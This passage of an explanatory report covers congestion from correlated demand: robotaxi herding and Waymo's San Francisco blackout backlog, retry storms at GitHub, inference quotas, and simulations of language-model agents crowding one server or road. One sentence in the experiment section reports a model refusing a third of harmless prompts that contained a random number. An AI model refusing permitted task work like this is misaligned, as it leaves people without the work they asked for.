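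The same reasoning applies to idle taxis that follow one demand forecast to the same district. Under Chen and colleagues' pick-up formula, most of the extra taxis would find no passengers. Evidence from real fleets is much weaker. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) reports complaints from Westchester residents that Waymo cars kept parking on their blocks at all hours. A shared forecast could explain this, but so could a nearby depot or plenty of free kerb space.

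### Delayed information and oscillating traffic

Vehicles that respond to traffic conditions can herd repeatedly if their information is out of date. They leave a crowded road together and crowd the next one, but the new crowding appears in their information only after many more vehicles have joined it. In the routing model by Chotibut and colleagues, traffic swung between two roads because drivers overreacted to the previous day's travel times. Delayed information can cause similar swings within a single day.

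Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, modelled this with two identical roads and a steady stream of vehicles. The travel time on a road is

T = (e^N − 1) ÷ N,

where N is the amount of traffic on it and T is 1 when the road is empty. Each arriving driver compares the reported travel times and is more likely to take the faster road. If the reports are equal, half the drivers take each road. If one road is reported to be slower by a full empty-road travel time, 27% of drivers still take it.

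With up-to-date reports, a small imbalance between the two roads disappears. With a short delay, traffic swings back and forth a few times and then settles. Beyond a critical delay, each swing is larger than the last. Eventually one road fills up so much that vehicles enter faster than they leave, and it jams. Nearly all the new arrivals then take the other road, which jams too. In the example that Krall and colleagues plot, both roads jam even though they receive only about 85% of the traffic they could carry together.

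The critical delay, calculated from the model's equations, falls as traffic increases. It is about 21 times the travel time on an empty road when traffic is at 77% of the two roads' capacity, 5.5 times at 85% and 3.1 times at 93%. For roads that take five minutes when empty, these delays are about 105, 28 and 16 minutes. A navigation service that updates every few minutes would therefore be safe in this model, even in fairly heavy traffic.

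But the result also depends on how strongly vehicles respond. If they respond five times as strongly to a difference in travel time, the critical delay at 85% of capacity falls from 28 minutes to less than four. Software that always picks the road with the shortest reported time responds more strongly still. Some human drivers ignore the reported times or stick to a habit, so autonomous vehicles could make traffic unstable with information that is recent enough to keep it stable when people drive.

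Krall and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated individual vehicles on a five-by-five grid of streets. With longer delays, it took less traffic for half of the runs to end in a jam, and traffic swung between alternative routes before both filled up. They did not test a real street map, so the size of these effects in a city is unknown.

Better sensors cannot remove the delay entirely. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes a simulation in which a stalled vehicle blocks part of a main road and drivers can take a slower bypass. Travel time can be measured only when a vehicle finishes the route, so a jam makes the information older just when drivers need it most. When drivers used these measurements, strong oscillations followed.

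A central planner can cause the same swings. In *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, a program repeatedly simulated the city's traffic and then moved some trips to faster routes. If one of two similar routes was slower, the program moved every trip it was reconsidering to the other, which was slower in the next simulation. A central planner prevents this only if it accounts for the effect of its own instructions.

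### The San Francisco power cut

Vehicles can also act alike because they follow the same rule. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for an answer.

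Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that these requests overwhelmed the people answering them. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed answers and, in some cases, added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

Waymo's later filing to the California regulator (2026) gives the timing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

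The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as traffic, so it overstates the number caused by slow answers. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently because it counted each stop as a separate car. It also reported at least 63 manual retrievals. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

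Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all of them were available and each check took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. They could keep up with 120 requests a minute, but at 160 the queue would grow by 20 cars a minute, and 200 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. Congestion theory models this as a queue with a fixed service rate. Cars waiting at a junction also hold up the traffic behind them, including other robotaxis.

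San Francisco's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

Soon after the outage, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suggested that the cars might have lost contact with their assistants because the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo instead attributes the delays to the volume of requests. The evidence for this comes mainly from Waymo itself, and poor reception may have made the backlog worse.

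Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. It is sensible for a car to ask for help at an unfamiliar junction. The trouble arose because hundreds of cars followed the same rule during the same event, with one small team to answer them. In a small fleet, even simultaneous requests would have been few enough to answer quickly. Waymo says it introduced the checks as a precaution in its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

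The power cut differs from the charger example in that the average number of requests rose along with their correlation. But both show why average demand is a poor guide to how much capacity a fleet needs. A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to request help at once, whereas on an ordinary day they request it at different times and for unrelated reasons.

Central dispatch did not prevent the jam. Waymo's dispatcher decides which car serves which passenger, but each car's onboard software decides when to ask for help, and every car runs the same software. The cars also share an owner and an objective, so the failure was miscoordination rather than conflict. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistants treat each car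 as independent.

Smaller incidents have had similar causes. In November 2026, 23 Waymo cars queued behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) reports that the van had apparently stopped in a traffic lane and that the cars would not cross a double solid line to pass it. If the drivers had been human, a few would probably have gone round.

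### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is for each vehicle to choose randomly and independently, as the cruising taxis in Manhattan did. With 100 vehicles and 50 chargers, each vehicle would toss a coin to decide whether to charge now or wait. However, each vehicle has to know how many others are seeking a charger and how many chargers are free. It must also wait if it loses the toss, which is easier to arrange within one company than between rivals.

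Traffic advice can follow the same principle by reaching only some vehicles. Krall and colleagues tested this on their street grid by informing a fraction of the drivers and letting the others choose at random among the shortest routes. When information was 5 or 15 time units old, informing fewer drivers allowed the grid to carry more traffic, until too many drivers were unaware that the central streets were busier than the outer ones. With a delay of 15, the grid could carry more traffic when no drivers had information than when all of them did.

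The same measure did harm when information was only one time unit old, because every uninformed driver then went without a useful report. Passengers in an uninformed vehicle may also be delayed, because it chooses its road at random and may pick a slow one. A company could rotate the uninformed role among its vehicles so that no passenger faces this risk every day.

Krall and colleagues also tried giving everyone the same information but averaging it over a longer period, which keeps a brief peak from sending all the drivers elsewhere. On the two roads, this almost always helped when the information was ten time units late. At five, it helped only if the averaging period was long enough, and at one it reduced the amount of traffic the roads could carry. Averages include old measurements, so they add further delay. An operator therefore needs to know how late its information is to tell whether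 averaging will help.

When strong oscillations appeared in the Dallas simulations, the researchers discarded the latest plan and re-routed a smaller share of trips. Re-routing fewer trips limits the damage from any one decision, but a fleet that moves only a tenth of its vehicles at a time will be slower to leave a road that is really blocked.

Another approach is to predict how long a road will take a vehicle that enters it now. In the simulation with the stalled vehicle, drivers who used predicted travel times did better than those who used current ones. The prediction has to account for how everyone who receives it will respond, or those responses will make it wrong. Just telling vehicles that others have the same advice may not be enough. The title of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) summarises what happened when researchers tried this.

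Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, design the reported information to keep traffic stable. For parallel routes between two places, they describe a class of reports, based on the traffic on each route, that leads to a single stable equilibrium and prevents any route from becoming congested. In their numerical example, the reports reduced total travel time and remained credible. But the method works only if vehicles act on the reports. A robotaxi company whose cars measure traffic themselves could ignore reports that differ from its own data, and could gain by doing so. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) presents an algorithm that uses recommendations to steer automated agents as they learn to choose routes, and cautions that the model does not apply directly to people.

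Reservations can eliminate the swings. If a booking system gives exactly 50 of the 100 vehicles a charger, one vehicle's success makes another's slightly less likely. The correlation is −1/99, so the formula gives a variance of 25 × (1 − 99/99) = 0, with no queues and no unused chargers.

Reservations require communication and reliable arrival times. The charging method by Perukari and Khoroshevskaya works like a booking system, and it left fewer vehicles short of energy than charging in random order did. But it requires repeated rounds of messages, and a fleet split into groups that cannot reach each other could book the same charger twice. A booked charger also stands idle if its vehicle is stuck in traffic, unless the system releases the booking and another vehicle is nearby.

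None of these remedies fits the power cut well. A car should not decide at random whether a junction is safe, and it cannot book an assistant for an emergency that nobody expects. More assistants would help, and Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called a hearing on the outage, wants Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in emergencies. The company would then have to pay for people it rarely needs, or train others to step in.

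Waymo has instead reduced the number of confirmation requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act earlier. Marking a region replaces many separate checks with one shared judgement, which is much faster, but a wrong judgement could mislead every car in the region.

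A fleet-wide update can correct such a mistake in every car, but only after somebody has found it. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems at closed motorway lanes and at junctions where people direct the traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a software update was enough to fix the problems. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several of the company's cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco the same month and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo again had to suspend service there.

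## How deployed AI agents get compute and tools

An AI agent that fixes a software bug may call a language model dozens of times, read a project's code, look something up on a website and run the project's tests. Each step takes capacity that other agents also use. No central dispatcher coordinates agents across the whole system, just as none coordinates rival robotaxi companies. Each provider decides whom to admit to its service, and the program that runs an agent decides when to send a request.

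### What agents share

| Resource | Usual owner | Who gets in | What happens when it is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference (running a trained model) | AI developer or cloud company | Paying customers, up to a quota | Requests wait, or the service rejects them |
| GPU clusters (the chips that train and run models) | Cloud companies and AI developers | The owner's own teams and customers with contracts | Jobs queue, or customers look for chips elsewhere |
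| Programming interfaces to data and software | The company that offers them | Account holders, up to a rate limit | The service rejects requests for a while |
| Websites | The publisher | Usually anybody | Pages load slowly or not at all |
| Code repositories | A hosting company such as GitHub | Anybody can read public projects, and members can change them | Downloads and searches fail, and changes wait |
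| Test systems | The hosting company, or a project with its own machines | Each project's automated jobs | Tests start late or never |

Inference slows down as more customers share the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI hardware, models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. Each user sends 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and gets 1,000 back. Under ideal conditions, the rack answers a group of B users in

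869 + 0.5B milliseconds if B is below about 870, and 1.5B milliseconds if B is higher.

Adding users to a small group is efficient because the rack loads the model from memory once for all of them. Above 870 users, another user adds nothing to the rack's total output and only slows the others down. With 1,200 users, a round takes 1.8 seconds. One more user delays each of the 1,200 by 1.5 milliseconds, for a total of 1.8 seconds, which is as long as the newcomer's own round.

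Agents use more of this capacity than people who chat with a model, because they send long inputs with code, documents and the results of earlier steps. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second in reply to inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in reply to inputs of 128,000, so each output token takes forty times as much capacity with the longer inputs. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reported in August 2026 that agents' requests dominate the traffic on commercial inference servers.

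Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Demand may be growing faster. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that it was growing about tenfold a year. If both rates continued, demand per unit of capacity would more than double in a year.

But Epoch AI bases its demand estimate on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, which mix small models with large ones. It calls its estimates highly uncertain. Its range for demand (200 million to 4 billion tokens a second) overlaps with its range for supply (500 million to 20 billion), so the estimates do not establish a worldwide shortage.

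Inside an AI company, agents compete for chips with other work, such as training new models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. But the leading AI labs do not use most of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI, so a shortage at one lab does not necessarily mean a shortage everywhere.

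### One request under load

Suppose a company runs 20 coding agents on Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic. The company's requests must first pass a quota check, and the quota depends on its customer tier. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a company in the Start tier may send this model up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute. If each agent sends two requests a minute, each with 50,000 input tokens, the 20 agents use the entire token quota with only 40 requests.

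All of an organisation's agents share one quota, so a 21st agent would compete with the other 20 for tokens. Anthropic does not count input read from a cache towards the quota. If 80% of each request comes from the cache, each request counts as 10,000 tokens and the quota is enough for 100 agents. A company can also set a separate limit for each of its workspaces to stop one team's agents from using the whole quota.

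The quota refills continuously, using a method called a token bucket. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a short burst can exceed it even when the total for the minute is low. Anthropic also limits sudden increases in usage, so an organisation that starts many agents at once may have requests rejected for that reason alone.

A request that passes the quota check still needs a free place on a server. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums and does not guarantee customers the full amount. If too many customers use their quotas at the same time, some have to wait or try again.

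Customers can influence how soon their requests are processed by choosing a service tier. Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*, a developer's guide, describes priority, standard and batch service, with batch requests at half the standard price. A Start-tier customer can have up to 200,000 batch requests in the queue. Batch service suits an agent that summarises old documents overnight, but a coding agent usually needs each answer before it can take its next step.

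If the service rejects a request, it returns an error code. According to Respan, a software company, code 429 means the customer has exceeded its own limit, while 529 means the service is overloaded. A customer can get a 429 while many servers are idle, so a large number of 429s does not prove that agents are crowding one another out.

The service also returns figures that help the customer decide when to try again. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists them for the Claude models it offers: the customer's limits, how much is left, when the limits reset and, after a rejection, how many seconds to wait. These figures describe the customer's own allowance and don't include how many other customers are waiting.

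The program around the model then sends the request again, often automatically. The model may never receive the error. In that case, a programmer set the retry rule, and replacing the model with a more considerate one would not change it.

### How retries keep a service overloaded

Retries help when a fault is brief and affects few customers, but they do harm when many requests fail together. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. In one second 300 arrive, so it handles 100 and rejects 200. After that it handles new requests first, which leaves room for 20 retries a second.

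If every rejected program tries again after exactly one second, the service receives 280 requests in the next second, then 260, then 240. Demand stays above capacity for nine seconds after the one-second peak.

Rejecting a request also takes work, because the service has to read it and check who sent it. If ten rejections take as much capacity as one successful request, the service rejects 222 requests in the first second, 225 in the second and 227 in the third. It never recovers by itself. After about 35 seconds it only rejects requests, although just 80 new ones arrive each second.

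Exponential backoff means doubling the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. It gives an overloaded service time to recover, but programs that failed together still return together. In this example, with rejections that cost nothing, 20 programs get through at each attempt and the service has room to spare while the others wait. The last 20 succeed at the tenth attempt, after

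1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 seconds,

or 17 minutes. Many programs cap the wait or give up earlier.

Jitter breaks up the group by making each wait random. When the limit is four seconds, each program waits a random time between zero and four seconds. All 200 retries still arrive within the first second, and 20 succeed. The other 180 spread out over two seconds, in which 40 succeed, and the remaining 140 over four seconds, in which 80 succeed. The last 60 arrive over eight seconds, at seven or eight a second, and nearly all succeed immediately. The table is based on the assumption that each round finishes before the next begins.

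| Retry rule | Total rejections | Time until the last request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Try again every second | 1,100 | 10 seconds |
| Double the wait each time | 1,100 | 17 minutes |
| Double the wait and add jitter | About 580 | About 15 seconds |

Retrying every second is the fastest rule in the table only because the table assumes that rejections use no capacity. If ten rejections used as much capacity as one success, retrying every second would never clear the backlog, while doubling the wait between retries, with jitter, would still clear it in about 15 seconds.

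A service can accidentally cause programs to retry at the same time. If 20 agents from one company exceed the company's quota together and all wait exactly the number of seconds given in the error message, they will all retry at once. Adding a few random seconds to each wait would avoid this. Anthropic's monthly spending caps have a similar effect on a larger scale. An organisation that reaches its cap loses access until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless it gets a higher limit. Agents from every organisation still over its cap can therefore resume work at the same moment.

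On 17 August 2026, retries prolonged a large outage at GitHub, the Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's open-source software. According to GitHub's incident report (GitHub, 2026), traffic reached a new peak and one component failed to add capacity. About 20% of requests to the website and its programming interfaces failed. Slow replies from one internal service then triggered a bug in VS Code, a popular code editor, that could cause one failure to set off many new requests.

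Traffic to the service that authorises the use of Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but this service took until 21:02. Engineers blocked the requests and then gradually let them back in. A fault in conventional software caused the extra traffic, so the outage is evidence of what retries can do to a service that agents depend on, but not of a decision by any AI agent.

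*The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026) announces limits on retries, "retry budgets" and variable timeouts between GitHub's services. A retry budget usually caps retries as a share of normal traffic. With a budget of 10%, the service in the example would get at most eight retries a second on top of its 80 new requests, and it could handle them all.

Retries had also caused trouble at GitHub a year earlier, on 12 August 2025. They at first hid a connection problem in its search system, but queued retries then overwhelmed the machines that distribute the traffic. Up to 75% of searches failed, according to GitHub (2025).

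### Who sets an agent's objective

The developer of a model shapes its objective through training, for example by rewarding correct answers and finished tasks. The developer can also write system instructions, which the model receives before the user's task. A reward for finishing a task usually doesn't include a penalty for delaying other customers. A developer that runs its own servers has a reason to train models to use fewer tokens, but its aim is to reduce its own costs.

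The company that deploys an agent adds its own instructions and sets a budget. Anthropic lets its customers set a monthly spending limit below the cap for their tier. Budgets can be large. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, an average of about 700 million each.

A budget limits how much compute an agent uses but seldom when it uses it. At a fixed price per token, a request at the busiest time of day costs the same as one in the middle of the night, although it delays many more people. The discount for batch requests comes closest to a congestion charge because customers pay less if they can wait, but the discount is the same whether the servers are full or empty.

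The user sets the task and often the deadline. A user who wants a bug fixed before lunch may give it to five agents and keep the best result. If the company pays, the four discarded attempts cost the user nothing, but they may make other customers wait longer.

A developer, a company and a user can therefore each act sensibly while other customers bear the delay they cause. Providers try to contain this delay by capping each customer's use, which Anthropic says is partly meant to ensure "fair distribution of resources among users". But these caps give an agent no reason to use less than its limit when the servers are busy.

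### When agents crowd out other agents

An incident shows that agents compete with one another only if they share a limit and some agents' work fails because other agents have used the capacity. An incident on 9 February 2026 involving GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent, which carries out programming tasks, came close to meeting this standard. According to GitHub's *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026), traffic to the agent's interfaces surged past an internal rate limit, and 154,000 users saw failed requests over about six hours.

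Requests succeeded again after GitHub raised the limit, so its servers could evidently handle more traffic. Users had been competing for an allowance that GitHub had set too low, not for scarce machines. Some of the requests were checks of agents' configurations, which an editing program may send without any decision by a model. The surge could therefore have come from more working agents or from software that checked too often.

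A second incident, on 9 April, delayed jobs for GitHub's cloud agent. GitHub (2026) bypassed a faulty cache and moved traffic to a path less exposed to rate limits. It then introduced separate limits for individual interfaces, so that heavy use of one would be less likely to block the others. The cache contributed to the delays, so this case is weaker evidence that agents' demand alone exceeded a limit.

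Customers of AI companies have also complained about tighter limits. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, the interviewer asked Lennart Heim, an AI policy expert, about developers who saw rate limits and blocks on third-party tools as signs of a compute shortage. The developers may be right, but a company can also tighten limits to prevent abuse or protect its revenue. The only direct evidence of agents displacing one another's work is therefore two incidents at one company, and neither shows whose agents displaced whose.

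### When automated traffic overloads a shared service

*An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) gives more evidence that agents add to the load on services that people also use. GitHub names agents as the main cause of its growth. In October 2025 it began work on a tenfold increase in capacity, and by February 2026 it had decided it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. Monthly commits, which are saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by August. These totals include people's work as well as agents', and GitHub has a commercial interest in describing agents as popular because it sells one. Still, growth accelerated sharply from late December 2025, when programmers began to use agents much more, which fits GitHub's account.

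Each proposed change can also create work for code storage, search, permissions, notifications and automated tests, so a limit in any of these can delay the others. In very large projects, thousands of proposed changes a day may go through a queue before joining the main version of the code.

GitHub's test system, Actions, failed twice in August 2026 because it had too little spare capacity. According to GitHub (2026), a routine update on 6 August briefly took some of its servers out of use, and the rest could not handle the load. During the recovery, the machines that run the tests received jobs that were no longer valid and kept retrying them, which delayed the valid jobs behind them. The incident lasted almost 11 hours.

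On 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a database that was already near its limit, and tests began to queue. GitHub had no automatic way to limit incoming work, so engineers did it by hand, and their first limits were slightly too high to protect the database. GitHub blames the failure on infrastructure that had not kept up with the growth of Actions. Agents probably contributed to that growth, but GitHub does not attribute either outage to them.

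Some automated traffic has nothing to do with a customer's task. Scrapers copy pages or files in bulk, and botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers, can flood a service with requests. GitHub suspects that a botnet overloaded its search system on 27 April 2026. Scraping attacks on file downloads also hindered its recovery on 17 August. These cases are not coordination failures among AI agents, even if some scrapers collect material for AI companies, because the attacker and the service share no aim and the attacker may want the service to fail.

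Two other incidents affected people browsing GitHub without signing in. On 22 December 2025, a sudden rise in traffic, mainly to search, disrupted the site for these visitors but had no effect on signed-in users, according to GitHub (2026). GitHub (2026) also reports that on 8 June 2026, abusive automated traffic caused about 17% of signed-out requests to the affected pages to time out, with a peak near 34%. A site can give each registered user a quota, but it has a harder time distinguishing people from programs when neither is signed in, so measures against automated traffic may also block people.

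## Herding and overload among language-model agents

GitHub's outages cannot show whether language models would crowd a server through their own choices, because conventional software sent many of the requests. Several research groups have studied this in simulations where the models make the choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report the most detailed of these experiments, which used 16 agents and two simulated servers, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

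### Two servers and an outdated report

Each agent has one job to finish before a deadline. In every round, it either sends the job to server A or server B, or waits. Server A can process six jobs per round, and server B can process two. If a server receives more jobs than it can process, it accepts as many as it can at random and rejects the rest. Rejected agents can try again in the next round. The agents cannot communicate, but they all read the same status report, which shows the servers' capacity from two rounds earlier.

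In a control, neither server failed. The agents ran on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and a traffic report showed them how many requests each server had received, processed and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose server A first. A processed six jobs, and the ten rejected agents moved to server B. B processed two, and the remaining eight agents returned to A. The last two jobs went through in the fourth round.

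Every job was finished, so the harm was delay. Jobs waited an average of 1.25 rounds. When the researchers hid the traffic report, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the average wait was 0.83 rounds. Sending six jobs to A and two to B each round would have cut the average wait to 0.5 rounds.

In the main experiment, A is out of service for two rounds and recovers in the third. The status report still lists A as unavailable until the deadline, which falls after the fourth round. Among agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, the traffic report cut missed deadlines from 74% to 20%, because it could reveal a success at A before the status report showed the recovery.

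The status report can show a success with A only after an agent has tried it. In a test where the agents had only ever used B, none of 1,152 decisions went to A, even when they were reminded that the status report might be out of date. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A might recover once and would then stay available. With this explanation and a detailed layout of the status report, 58% of the Luna agents and 99% of the Haiku agents tried A. The Luna groups finished 7.5 of eight possible jobs, compared with 6.1 for the Haiku groups, because some of the Luna agents stayed with B and used its capacity.

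### After one agent succeeds

Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first three rounds to study what happens after a discovery. One agent succeeded at A in the third round, which left nine agents with one round to go. Some groups then received a record of that success. All nine Haiku agents chose A in each of the 24 groups that had both the record and the explanation of recovery.

If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs finished is

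min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Nine requests to A therefore finish six jobs and leave B idle. Seven to A and two to B would finish eight.

The record was correct, and it reduced the share of the original 16 jobs that missed the deadline from 29.7% to 18.8% for Haiku. But all nine agents had the same prompt and could not observe one another, so each choice was a separate draw from the same probabilities. If every agent chooses A with probability p, the expected number of finished jobs is highest, at 7.40, when p is about 0.74. Haiku agents always chose A. With a compact status report, 74% of Luna agents chose A and groups finished 7.33 jobs. With the detailed layout, 98% chose A and groups finished 6.17 jobs.

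Any agent at A could have improved its own chances by leaving, so selfishness does not explain the crowding. When eight others choose A, a ninth agent gets its job processed with probability 6/9 at A and with certainty at B. In Pigou's example, by contrast, each driver has good reason to be on the crowded road. Selfish agents that knew the numbers would each choose A with probability 0.81 and finish 7.29 jobs on average. That is about a tenth of a job fewer than with the best independent choice, whereas herding reduced the total by 1.4 jobs. The failure was therefore closer to miscoordination than to conflict, although each agent had only its own job to finish.

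The agents did not know that nine of them remained. Telling them made no difference for Haiku, but it shifted Luna towards A with one layout and away from A with the other.

The researchers repeated the last round with five models and 24 groups per condition. The table gives the average number of jobs finished out of eight. For the last column, each agent's prompt also contained a random number between 0 and 1, with no instruction on how to use it.

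| Model | Choices of A after the record (of 216) | Without the record | With the record | With the record and a private number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 215 | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

No model reached 7.40 with the record alone. Four models sent nearly everything to A, including Sol and Opus, which ran with more reasoning than the others. Gemini, a Google model, made the opposite mistake and lost work by sending about six agents per group to a server with room for two. Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number, which lowered its last figure.

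The crowding that followed the record is more certain than how much the record helped. Without the record, the share of Luna agents choosing A varied by date from 27% to 52%, although their prompts were identical. When many agents already chose A, the record added little or nothing.

Crowding also costs nothing if the chosen server can finish the work in time. Suppose n jobs and h rounds remain, and the servers process a and b jobs a round. Sending every job to A then wastes

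min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs that the two servers together could have finished. With nine jobs and one round, this is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with a second round, it is zero, and Haiku's results matched the formula exactly. But when A recovered to a capacity of only three, the record did harm. It drew 91% of the Luna agents to A and reduced finished jobs from 4.71 to 3.75 out of a possible five.

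### Why distinct numbers spread demand

A private number could help because it differs between agents or just because the prompt contains a number. To find out which, Ezaki and colleagues drew 24 random numbers and showed each one to nine agents. In one condition, the nine agents with the same number formed a group. In the other, all nine members of a group had different numbers. Both conditions used the same 216 prompts, and only the grouping changed.

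| Model | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol chose A 160 times when group members shared a number and 158 times when they did not, so its overall preference barely changed. Sharing a number did change which agents chose A together. In an earlier run, none of the 150 agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, while 44 of the 66 with a higher number did. So if all nine members of a group have the number 0.3, they all go to A and leave B idle. If they all have 0.9, most go to B, which can process only two of their jobs. Across many groups, about three quarters of the requests still go to A, but hardly any group splits its requests usefully between A and B.

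With different numbers, a typical group has two or three high ones, so two or three agents go to B and the rest to A. Nine of Sol's 24 groups finished all eight jobs this way, and none did with a shared number. With a shared number, 17 groups sent every agent to A and finished six jobs each. The other seven sent at most two agents to A and finished three jobs on average. In the variance formula for correlated requests, switching from shared to different numbers left the probability p unchanged and lowered the correlation r from nearly 1 to about 0.

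Chance still limits the result, because some groups have no high numbers and others have five. It also limited an explicit rule that told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A. Sol and Haiku followed this rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average, so even Haiku can spread out if the rule determines every choice. Luna was also tested with a looser rule, which told agents with low numbers to choose B and let the others decide. In one test, this rule reduced finished jobs from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the free agents also chose B. In another, where the agents also knew that nine remained, it increased finished jobs from 7.12 to 7.67.

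Finishing eight jobs every time requires somebody to assign the places, as a booking system does for chargers. Ezaki and colleagues suggest an AI coordinator, which would be a central dispatcher, that assigns jobs one at a time and updates the remaining capacity after each. They also suggest comparing it with a simple scheduling program, which would also be a central dispatcher and might do as well.

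### A warning about other drivers

The same researchers had already found similar crowding on roads, in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, choose between two identical roads each day for 60 days. If n of them take a road, the trip lasts

20 + 80 × n/50 minutes,

which is 60 minutes with an even split and 100 if everyone takes the same road. Each agent has its own travel times from the last five days and may also receive a daily message. Independent coin flips would give an average of 60.8 minutes.

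| Daily message to all agents | Average trip, in minutes | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly everyone changes roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | Two thirds change roads every day |
| Name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | Both roads carry similar traffic |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 | About 96% stay on the crowded road |

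A one-sentence warning of a rush to the empty road added about half an hour to the average trip. Agents that expected the rush stayed where they were, so it never happened. The next day's message listed the same road as empty and repeated the warning. The warning prevented what it predicted, as a shared forecast can in the El Farol problem, but here the crowd stayed on one road. All ten simulated populations were still in this pattern after 100 days.

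As with the servers, any agent on the crowded road could have gained by switching. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched would need 26.4. Each agent had a record of its own slow trips but rarely acted on it.

The warning also lengthened trips for other models, but by less. It added about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled permanently on one road. Switching on GPT-5.4 mini's step-by-step reasoning cut its average trip time with the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. More reasoning did not always help, however. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded one road even without the warning, and its trips averaged 92 minutes.

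The format of a message can matter as much as the model. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents move around a circle after reading the others' relative positions. Every group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, but none did when given histograms. Claude agents showed the opposite pattern when the agents' positions influenced one another more strongly. An operator therefore cannot assume that a message format that is safe with one model will be safe with another.

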